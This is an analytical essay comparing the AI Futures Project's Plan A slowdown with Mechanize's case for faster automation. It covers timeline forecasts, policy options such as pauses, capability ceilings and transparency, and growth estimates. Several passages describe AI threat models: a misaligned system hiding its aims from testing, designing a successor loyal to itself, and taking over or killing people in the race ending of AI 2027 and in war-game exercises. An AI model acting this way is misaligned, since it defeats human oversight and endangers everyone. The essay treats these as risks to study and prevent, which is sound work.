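# Why similar automation forecasts lead to opposite policy advice on slowing AI

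## The two groups and what they forecast

The AI Futures Project and the founders of the company Mechanize both expect AI to take over nearly all human work, with explosive economic growth to follow, but they give opposite advice. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow the last steps towards machines that outthink people, and to let outsiders observe that work. Mechanize's founders believe that nobody can stop full automation and that it should come sooner.

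The two groups forecast similar outcomes, but their dates have differed by decades. The gap narrowed between late 2023 and late 2026 but did not close.

### The people

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that writes detailed scenarios. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and said they were aiming for accuracy and not making recommendations. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. His co-authors included Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who now leads the group's regular forecast updates. In July 2026, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommended Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence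 until 2040.

Mechanize launched in April 2025, when Fortune reported that Tamay Besiroglu was leaving Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute he had co-founded in 2022, to start the company with two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. In their launch announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *You Better Mechanize*, the founders gave their aim as "the full automation of the economy", which they planned to pursue by producing simulated workplaces and training data for AI.

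Erdil has since taken another job. In November 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as a researcher at Google DeepMind in a debate with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's newest figures are therefore his own, not the company's.

### The milestones

Much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different events. Full automation means that AI and robots can do virtually every job a person can, at lower cost. Remote-work automation means only that AI can do the jobs people now do entirely through a computer. Mechanize's founders have mostly forecast remote-work automation and its effect on economic growth.

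The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company will reach certain milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is much better than those experts.

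A company could pass the first two of these milestones while most office workers elsewhere kept their jobs. Much of the dispute between the two groups is over whether the later milestones would then follow within months. If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement may speed up the next, and people call this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion. The two groups disagree about a version that needs no new hardware. As Erdil described it to Patel, the stock of computer chips stays fixed while AI systems learn to use it more efficiently, gaining many factors of ten before the loop fizzles out, so that perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months.

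An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of society against the will of humans. In the same debate, Kokotajlo forecast that misaligned AI would probably be in charge within a couple of years unless governments or companies slowed AI development substantially. Patel had described him as expecting AI to kill everyone in that time. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that his claim was about humans losing control and that he did not think everyone would probably be dead.

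### The same question in 2023

*AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue hosted by Oliver Habryka in November 2023, offers the oldest and clearest comparison. In it, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063), meaning each thought AI was as likely as not to reach that point by the date given.

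Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI and when someone could afford it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation needed was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, largely because he expected training mostly on short tasks, with a little on long ones, to be enough. Cotra expected more difficulty than he did in turning a capable AI model into a working product.

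Erdil's median of forty years combined two possibilities. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would find that such a model had captured all or most of what mattered. In that case, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to human-level AI and defaulted to much longer timelines. He also distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, whereas Kokotajlo thought that how wild a conclusion seemed was a poor guide to whether it was true.

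### The spring of 2025

A year and a half later, on an Epoch podcast where he and Barnett compared their forecasts, Erdil said he had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and how fast the leading companies' revenue would grow. He gave the revenue much more weight. In 2023 he had thought these companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year after ten years, but he now expected them to reach that range around 2028 or 2029. He cut his forecast from 40 years to about 30. He also restated the question as when AI could do any job that could in principle be done remotely, which is a harder test than replacing 99% of the jobs that were already remote.

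The two future co-founders disagreed widely about when economic growth in the United States, or perhaps the world, would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett said 10 to 15 years, while Erdil said more than 30 and settled on about 35. Barnett's median for growth of 30% a year was 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would be that fast even if an AI matched humans at everything and ran cheaply.

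In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* was published and Mechanize launched, Erdil gave an even shorter forecast. He told Patel, a Mechanize investor, that AI would be able to do literally everything people do remotely "around 2045". Besiroglu's estimate was about five years, or 20%, sooner.

Erdil (2025) explained the reasoning in an essay from the same month, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Erdil scaled that up to the world, allowing for countries with fewer such jobs, and took the result, roughly $20 trillion, as the yearly revenue that would mark the automation of all remote work. The chip maker Nvidia would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate. But revenue growth in young industries usually slows, so Erdil expected the rate to fall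 by about 30% with each doubling, and he ended up with a median of about 20 years. He kept a chance of around 30% for ten years or less.

He checked the result against computing power. If prices keep falling on trend, $1 will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ calculations in twenty years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ calculations a year, or about 10²⁶ a second, roughly ten times Erdil's estimate for all human brains combined.

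The revenue argument depends on a debatable assumption about price. If companies sold AI labour far below current wages, AI could be doing all remote work while revenue was still well below $20 trillion, and so sooner than the argument implies. Of Erdil's 2025 figures, the 35 years to fast growth should be paired with the 30 years to remote-work automation, because he gave both in one conversation. Nothing in the essay or the interview shows whether he also changed his growth date when he later gave the 20-year figure.

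The title *AI 2027* suggests more certainty about the date than its authors had. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario used this timeline because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

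### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April 2026 the group moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The main evidence was a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also decided that an Automated Coder would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year, instead of the three years he had required earlier. At a steady doubling every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He based it on his impression of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

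By August the group had two more methods, one of which extrapolates how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found that all three methods gave similar dates, slightly earlier than in April. They also graded their old scenario and judged that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The same update changed what the dates mean. Until then the authors had not settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what could happen if nobody interfered, and some had assumed one while their published notes implied the other. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast only what follows if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government followed the group's advice, the forecast dates would no longer apply, but that would not prove them wrong. Because of the change,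 the April dates are not strictly comparable with later ones.

The largest jump came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their individual estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 ranged from 35% to 65%. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's estimate is about automating AI research and has no bearing on whether automated research would quickly produce AI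 that beats experts at everything else.

Of Mechanize's three founders, only Erdil has a forecast made in 2026 and stated as a number. In the November debate, his median for full automation was 2040. The latest numbers stated by Besiroglu and Barnett date from spring 2025, before a year and a half of rapid progress. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a comparison from April 2026, includes medians for Erdil and Besiroglu, but only as marks on a chart, and its author admits that the common definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely.

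| Stated | Forecaster | Exact question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Kokotajlo, Cotra, Erdil | AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | 4, 13 and 40 years (about 2027, 2036, 2063) | Habryka |
| Spring 2025 | Erdil | AI can do any job that could in principle be done remotely | About 30 years (about 2055) | Erdil and Barnett |
| Spring 2025 | Barnett, Erdil | US or world growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row | 10–15 years; 30–35 or more | Erdil and Barnett |
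| Apr 2025 | Erdil, Besiroglu | AI can do literally everything done remotely | Around 2045; about five years sooner | Patel |
| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid 2028; mid 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project authors | Superhuman AI Researcher, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project authors | Top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 | 35–65% | Tadepalli |
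| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo, Erdil | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50%; 10–20% | Patel |
| Nov 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | Patel |

### How far the forecasts are similar

Both groups think that AI will eventually do virtually all work and that the economy will then grow explosively. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median answers to the 2023 question about remote jobs were 36 years apart. By November 2026 the gap was perhaps a dozen years, measured from a forecast of top-expert-dominating AI around the end of 2027 or soon after to Erdil's forecast of full automation in 2040. But these are different events. Full automation includes physical work, so part of the gap is the time that robots might take to catch up. Coincidentally, 2040 is also the year to which Plan A would postpone superintelligence.

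The disagreement about dates has narrowed more than the disagreement about the path. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their own research first. AI's remaining weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn, would then disappear, and the wider economy would change afterwards. In Erdil's 2025 essay, AI spreads through the economy first, and the resulting growth pays for the chips and supplies the data that better AI needs. Besiroglu told Patel that "intelligence explosion" was about as unhelpful a name for this process as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution, when farming, transport, law and finance all changed together.

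Even here Erdil has moved a little. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some time in the next decade, AI software would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much new hardware. In November 2026 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years. The definitions differ somewhat, but the odds did not fall even though the window shrank from ten years to three. Patel had expected a debate, but found that the two men agreed on a lot more than he had thought, including that civilisation needs a workable plan for such an event.

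Dates alone do not explain the opposite advice. In 2025, Barnett expected fast growth to arrive in less than half the time Erdil did, yet the two founded the same company to bring automation about. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were two years apart in April 2026, and three months later both put their names to Plan A. A later date does make delay look less urgent, and it leaves more time for problems to appear while AI is still weak. But moving Erdil's median to 2028 would not by itself make him an advocate of Plan A, because his position would also depend on what he expected powerful AI to do with its power.

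### What "slowing AI" can mean

"Slowing AI" covers several policies, and a person can favour some and reject others. The bluntest is a pause, in which companies stop developing more capable systems, either for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Erdil argued in the November debate that it is too early to pause, which leaves room for a pause later.

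A capability ceiling lets companies keep building and selling AI as long as no system passes an agreed level. Plan A is more like a ceiling than a pause, since its purpose is to hold back superintelligence in particular. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Under the group's November dates, the same 2040 target would require a longer delay. One way to enforce a ceiling is to limit the computing power used to develop AI. The AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model in August partly to estimate the effect of such limits.

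A third policy would impose a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to help build its successor. Customers could use the finished model immediately, so only the feedback loop would slow down. The delay would achieve a great deal if AI research is about to accelerate rapidly by itself, but rather little if progress has to wait for chips and data from a growing economy. Which path AI will take is disputed.

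Disclosure rules require companies to show outsiders what they are building but don't limit how fast they build it. Plan A requires this disclosure for research and algorithms, but not for trained models. Such rules could slow AI development by helping regulators see danger and step in early, or speed it up by letting companies that have fallen behind learn from what the leader has to publish.

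## The case for slowing down and opening up AI development

The AI Futures Project does not object to AI doing human work. It objects to the speed at which it expects this to happen, and to the order. AI companies are automating their own research first, and Kokotajlo thinks the world would be much better off if they automated other jobs first and saved their own for last. He made the case in July 2026 in a long interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice.)

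### The argument

The argument begins with AI taking over AI research inside a handful of companies. In July, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and his group's forecasts have moved earlier since.

Like Erdil, Kokotajlo bases his forecast partly on revenue. He estimates that an AI able to do every job would eventually earn about $40 trillion a year. But its makers might earn only $1 trillion to $4 trillion a year when they first had it, because they would still have to build enough computers to run it and wait for businesses to adopt it. If OpenAI's revenue keeps tripling every year, it will reach that range in the early 2030s. At that rate, going from $1 trillion to Erdil's higher threshold of $20 trillion would take less than three more years, so most of the gap between the early 2030s and Erdil's 2045 date comes from his assumption that growth will slow.

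Once AI does the research, a company could be running systems far more capable than anything it sells, without the public knowing what those systems can do or what values the company has trained into them. Kokotajlo's example is a chatbot that subtly favours its maker's preferred political candidate. The bias might sway an election if it stayed secret, because people would not know to guard against it.

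AI companies are racing one another, and the US government fears losing to China, so nobody wants to stop and check whether the systems are aligned. Kokotajlo thinks a few months of checking would not be enough anyway. A clever misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, and ordinary testing would then miss the most important failures. Developers will probably change their designs several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to stop and start again more than once. Safer designs may also need more time or computing power. He doubts anyone can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

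He therefore thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions. If they keep control, a tiny group may end up ruling everyone else. In an earlier interview with Rodriguez, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (October 2025), he said that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three models. About ten artificial minds, with values chosen by very few people, would then decide almost everything. He also worries about terrorists using AI, mass unemployment, and a war started by countries that see themselves falling behind, but he ranks these below loss of control and concentrated power.

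Someone who thinks alignment is easy could therefore still accept the conclusion. Kokotajlo says that anyone worried about AI dictatorship should like his plan even if they expect AI to be easy to control. It is much harder to reject the intelligence explosion and keep the rest of the argument. By his own account, a company with a six-month lead could not take over the world unless an intelligence explosion turned that lead into an enormous gap in ability. If Erdil is right that AI will mostly improve along with the wider economy, rivals will have time to catch up and regulators to react.

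### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The group's 2025 scenario has two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has handed most of its research to an AI system, and its staff find evidence that the system is misaligned. The ending depends on whether a committee of company leaders and government officials decides to keep using it.

In the race ending, development continues because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to the company. Officials come to rely on the successor's advice and give it more and more power, and when it no longer needs people, it kills them.

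In the slowdown ending, the committee stops using the system and brings in outside researchers, who go back to designs whose reasoning people can read. The government uses its emergency powers to give OpenBrain its competitors' computing power, so that the company can slow down without falling behind. According to a summary in TBPN Digest (2025), OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence aligned with the oversight committee and eventually releases it to the public, which leads to rapid growth. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and the United States gets its cooperation by offering it resources in space.

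So oversight makes the difference between extinction and survival, but survival still depends on a few people making the right choice and on researchers needing only months to fix the problem. Kokotajlo now says three months is nowhere near enough. The survivors also live under a superintelligence controlled by a small committee. 80,000 Hours introduced its interview by describing the scenario as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and treated neither as a success.

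### From disclosure to delay

The group's advice in 2025 was mostly about transparency. It wanted companies to publish the capabilities of their best systems, including unreleased ones. It also wanted them to publish their model specifications, which set out how a developer wants a model to behave, and their safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a catastrophe. It opposed training the most powerful systems in secret.

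Kokotajlo still recommends much of it as a first step, along with legal protection for whistleblowers. But by July 2026 the group also wanted a delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the launch of Plan A, the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The group disagrees with Mechanize's founders about how much control anyone has over the timing.

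The letter in "Plan A" comes from labels the group had been using internally, as Nick Marsh explained in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project. In the 2026 scenario, an American president must choose among several plans. Under Plan D, the default, companies race through an intelligence explosion as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the US gives up some of its lead over China to gain a few months for safety work. Under Plan B, it does the same but also sabotages Chinese AI to make the lead last longer. Plan S is a complete shutdown of new AI development, and Kokotajlo says he might switch to it if he came to believe such a ban could last for decades.

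### Plan A in order

Kokotajlo and colleagues call Plan A the least bad plan they know of, and a recommendation rather than a prediction, but the scenario mixes the two. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and some of the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the main assumption is that America makes only good decisions while every other country behaves as it plausibly would. Most of the events that follow are the group's guesses about what would happen if America took its advice.

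In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Each country declares where its AI chips are and lets the other inspect them. Alexander estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips. Companies then stop training new models for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Customers can keep using existing models in the meantime if somebody has already developed a way to convert data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Otherwise, Kokotajlo says, the two countries would have to switch the chips off, and he guesses that getting the new system working would take six to eighteen months.

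Training resumes under total research transparency. Frontier companies must do their research in data centres whose activity is public, including the code, training methods and model designs. Separate data centres serve customers, whose conversations stay private. The finished models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, stay secret. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model, and could remove its trained refusal to help with dangerous requests far more cheaply than training a new model from published code.

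The group argues that this much openness would let outside scientists check companies' safety claims and do alignment research on the newest systems, and would make hidden loyalties harder to train into a model. Companies would also have less reason to race, since they would have to share any better algorithm they found with all their competitors. Kokotajlo pushed for total transparency, though some of his co-authors thought more ordinary audits would probably be enough. He thinks it may be the part of the plan least likely to happen.

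Some readers want AI research to be less open. One commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement that governments should restrict AI knowledge as they restrict nuclear secrets, because published research might lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge how risky AI is.

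The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together during the early 2030s. They try to hold back new algorithms and let most of the progress come from additional chips, because a government can destroy chips but can't erase an algorithm that people already know. New data centres therefore have to be easy to destroy if the deal collapses. One way would be to give each country a switch that can disable the other's new chips. Another commenter on the announcement preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms keep improving at a slower pace, and thought that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

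The capability ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s at top-expert-dominating AI, which companies would have reached in 2030 without the deal. Kokotajlo calls this a sweet spot because the systems are good enough to transform the economy and do alignment research, and he thinks people can still control them. Researchers keep the models in secure data centres under constant monitoring until they have good reason to trust them. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but he thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. If alignment is still unsolved after that, the ceiling stays at the same level.

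In the scenario, they succeed by about 2040. People then give aligned AI the final say over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders continue to make policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows. Alexander says it comes this quickly only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time. The group settled on a delay of about a decade mainly because it expects the deal to end before a longer delay would.

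### Growth during the slowdown

Plan A would hardly feel like a slowdown to the people living through it. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that world output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Kokotajlo explains this by treating AI as a second population that works faster and more cheaply than people and grows as quickly as factories can make chips and robots. He expects this population to double once or twice a year. At first these workers are a small part of the economy and can do only desk jobs, so they have little effect on total growth. Once they can do physical work and outnumber people, the whole economy grows about as fast as their population does. This explanation doesn't require AI to become cleverer than the best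 human experts.

Growth becomes so fast that governments limit it to about one doubling a year. One reason, according to Alexander, is that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Governments enforce the limit by selling tradable permits for computing power and robots, and use the proceeds to fund a citizens' dividend.

The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, but an economy limited to doubling once a year could only quadruple in that time. Most of the increase must therefore come from the dividend taking a larger share of the economy or from the way the group adjusts for prices, so the $1.6 million figure is a poor guide to how much richer people would be.

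Alexander uses the scenario to answer people who fear that a slowdown would cost them the benefits of AI. He says that those hoping for double-digit growth in the 2030s would get triple-digit growth, and those who want a cure for cancer by 2050 would get it by 2035. He adds that if AI will produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

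The comparison also counts against Mechanize's founders, at least on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Plan A would bring growth of 30% a year more than a decade earlier than Barnett forecast in 2025, but only because the group expects AI to improve much sooner than he did. If his dates are right, Plan A would not bring that growth any sooner, and its limits on research might delay it. Compared with the group's own forecast for an unrestricted race, Plan A would still delay superintelligence, and any benefits a safe one could bring, by ten years.

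### Regulating at home first

Within weeks of publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wished the scenario had begun with America regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. He thought China would be more likely to take an offer seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices, and that domestic rules would also help if AI arrived before the negotiators finished.

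AI Futures Project published a set of such rules shortly afterwards in *How to pace the US frontier*. It wrote the piece after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The group had spent less than a week on the ideas and called them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A gentler version would let some research continue. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they had to publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Because safety and capabilities research overlap, the group assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% devoted directly to them. The publication requirement is meant to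 limit this, since a company that used its safety allocation to improve its products would be paying for research that its competitors could use for free.

Another rule would make companies wait perhaps nine months before using a newly trained model for AI research. The group suggests that people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming may be open to this rule, since they would expect it to have less effect. Someone like Erdil should therefore find it easier to accept than a general pause. It would also slow progress most at the highest levels of capability, whereas fixed limits on computing power delay progress mostly early on, when AI is weaker and extra time is less useful.

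Under the group's preferred system, which is also the hardest to run, independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the risk that its work would lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would set a maximum for that risk. As an illustration, the group supposes that an unrestricted race would bring a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to 40% while America stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, it calculates a limit of about 1% per company per month.

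The monthly limit of 1% per company fits the 40% total if the dangerous period lasts about eighteen months, since three companies each running that risk would reach a total of about 42%. But eighteen months is the group's figure for development at full speed. A slower transition would last longer, so it would need a lower monthly limit to keep the total at 40%. The group calls the limit enormously high, and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

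Everyone in the group would start slowing companies down sharply around the Automated Coder milestone, which their median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030. Some thought it would clearly be good to start immediately, while others thought this would have little or no benefit. The group estimates that without China's participation, domestic rules could delay AI development by about a year at most.

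### The authors' own odds

At the launch, the group put the chance that governments would adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate, according to Lawfare. Even if governments adopt the plan, he sees a roughly 15% chance that it ends in total catastrophe. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system early on because they wrongly believe it is safe. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down.

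He argues that all the alternatives to the plan are worse. But he thinks governments will probably not adopt it, so he remains pessimistic overall and does not expect anyone to solve alignment in time.

The group has also tested its ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI takes over AI research, and they usually end with superintelligent systems that could easily seize power if they were misaligned. In about ten, the players started from an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. Those exercises went much better on average, though some still failed. In one, the governments restricted computing power without finding out what companies were doing with it, and alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. In another,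 the AI was aligned, but the American president used it to become a dictator.

These exercises are useful for finding weak points in a plan, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is to succeed. This is because the person playing the AI often decides whether it is misaligned, and the Plan A games begin with the hardest political step already taken.

### Krier's objection

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He argues that societies have usually coped with new technology by muddling through, and should do so again except for a narrow set of dangers such as engineered diseases. In his view, a detailed plan for AI and the economy leaves too little room for trial and error. He also argues that people learn to make AI safe by building it. Researchers know much more about AI than they did a few years ago, he says, and would be far worse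 off if companies had stopped in 2019 at GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

The group answered him point by point in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, arguing that its plan would allow far more trial and error than a race would. In a race, companies would have a few months to try out ways of aligning their systems before having to trust those systems, whereas Plan A would give them ten years and make the results open to everyone. Private companies would still do the work, and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research. The group agreed that stopping at GPT-2's level would have been a mistake, which is why it wants development to continue up to roughly the most capable AI that people can control.

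The reply is strong if a mistake with superintelligence could be permanent, because there would be no chance to learn from it and try again. It does less to answer Krier's worry about institutions. A country that adopted Plan A would make several untested changes at once, including compulsory publication of research and a joint ceiling with a rival power, and these might be hard to reverse if they turned out badly. One reader similarly commented below the reply that Krier could reasonably see compulsory transparency as too large a change to make at the start, and that the group was treating some disagreements as misrepresentations. A member of the group conceded that Plan A would increase government involvement in AI, and that this was a real drawback for anyone who expected governments to handle it badly.

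Krier also objects that companies will put less effort into finding new algorithms if they have to give them away. The group accepts this and counts it as an advantage, because it wants fewer new algorithms.

The same member thought the main disagreement was about whether AI much smarter than people is possible at all. The member pointed out that Krier doubts the economy will grow by 50% in 2032 and thinks the group moves too quickly from capable software to robots that can replace nearly all workers. Another reader replied that someone could expect superintelligence and still disagree about how quickly it would change the economy. Doubts about AI's potential cannot explain why Mechanize's founders oppose a slowdown.

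## The case for automating everything sooner

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that the benefits of automating all work would probably far outweigh the drawbacks. They think governments might delay full automation but cannot prevent it, so in their view slowing AI down would mostly make people wait longer for the benefits.

### Ordinary work and "geniuses in a data center"

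People who expect an intelligence explosion tend to think that AI's largest effects will come through research, with a company running millions of copies of a brilliant artificial scientist. In the launch announcement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Mechanize's founders wrote that most of AI's value would instead come from automating ordinary labour, not from "geniuses in a data center", an allusion to a phrase of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

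They measured the potential gain from automation by total wages, which are about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. Erdil estimates that American jobs that people can do from home account for $7.4 trillion, about two-fifths of the national total, so automating those jobs would leave most of the US wage bill untouched.

But today's wage bill is a poor measure of what new inventions would be worth. If a few thousand artificial researchers found much cheaper ways to make energy or medicines, the gains could be enormous even though the researchers had replaced hardly anyone. The founders answer that good ideas soon run into other shortages. According to Mowshowitz, they told Patel that a lack of good reasoning is not what holds the economy back. Mowshowitz found this absurd. He agreed that there are other bottlenecks but thought better reasoning would help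 people overcome those too, and he asked why societies spend so much on education if reasoning matters so little.

The founders also think jobs are more complicated than they look from outside. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said that travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, though people imagine it fills their days. He expected AI to be booking flights by the end of 2025 and did not think this would matter much.

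Mowshowitz replied that an AI that can do some parts of a job will probably soon be able to do the others. An employer who can automate nine-tenths of the work can also dismiss most of the staff without automating the rest. This is a good reason to expect job losses well before full automation, but a weaker objection to Erdil's dates, because he was forecasting when AI could do everything, including the last tenth.

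### What Mechanize sells

Mechanize builds simulated work tasks and sells them to the leading AI companies, which use them to train models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mechanize does not train models itself. Besiroglu compared building the tasks to making "a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

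Each task resembles the take-home test a company might give a job applicant. The model gets instructions, existing code and enough time to produce something complicated. One engineer takes about a week to make a task, and Mechanize tells recruits that most of that week goes into making the grader fair and consistent. Because ordinary software tests work only if the instructions spell out exactly what to build, the engineers combine them with a language model that can grade more open-ended work. They keep the tests because they are reliable, whereas the language model may give the same answer different scores.

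A good task exposes a real weakness in the model, such as settling an ambiguous design question on its own when it should have asked the people affected. In a bad task, the model fails because the engineer was careless. In Mechanize's example, a model scored zero because it had saved its finished work to its own copy of the project, while the grader checked only the original. New engineers most often underestimate what AI can already do, so the company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

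The business is based on what the founders think AI lacks. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued that models that beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks still needed constant supervision because of a shortage of data. The internet had supplied enough text for models to learn language, but nobody had collected comparable data for learning to do a job. They compared this to training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, on only the text available in 1980, which would have failed even with enough computing power.

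Their remedy has two stages. A developer first trains a model on records of professionals at work, so that it has at least some successes to build on. The model then practises in simulated workplaces. The founders expected that if these were rich and varied enough, models would stop learning narrow tricks and become generally competent. Eventually the models could learn from their own successes and mistakes in real jobs, as people do.

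The founders could argue this without believing that full automation was near. The Decoder reported that even Barnett, who gave the shortest forecast of the three, expected it to take 10 to 20 years before AI could do any computer-based job. If a lack of realistic practice was the main thing holding AI back, a small company that supplied that practice could bring those dates forward.

Mechanize started with software engineering, which Erdil and colleagues thought might be both one of the first office jobs AI automates and one of the last. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, long ago took over nearly all the writing of machine code, yet the number of software engineers kept growing. The founders expected AI to have a similar effect at first, as engineers moved from writing code to planning, testing and coordinating. To replace engineers altogether, an AI would have to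 do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, and by then it might have taken over much other office work. The AI Futures Project expects almost the reverse, predicting that AI companies will stop needing human programmers near the start of the process.

### The cost of waiting

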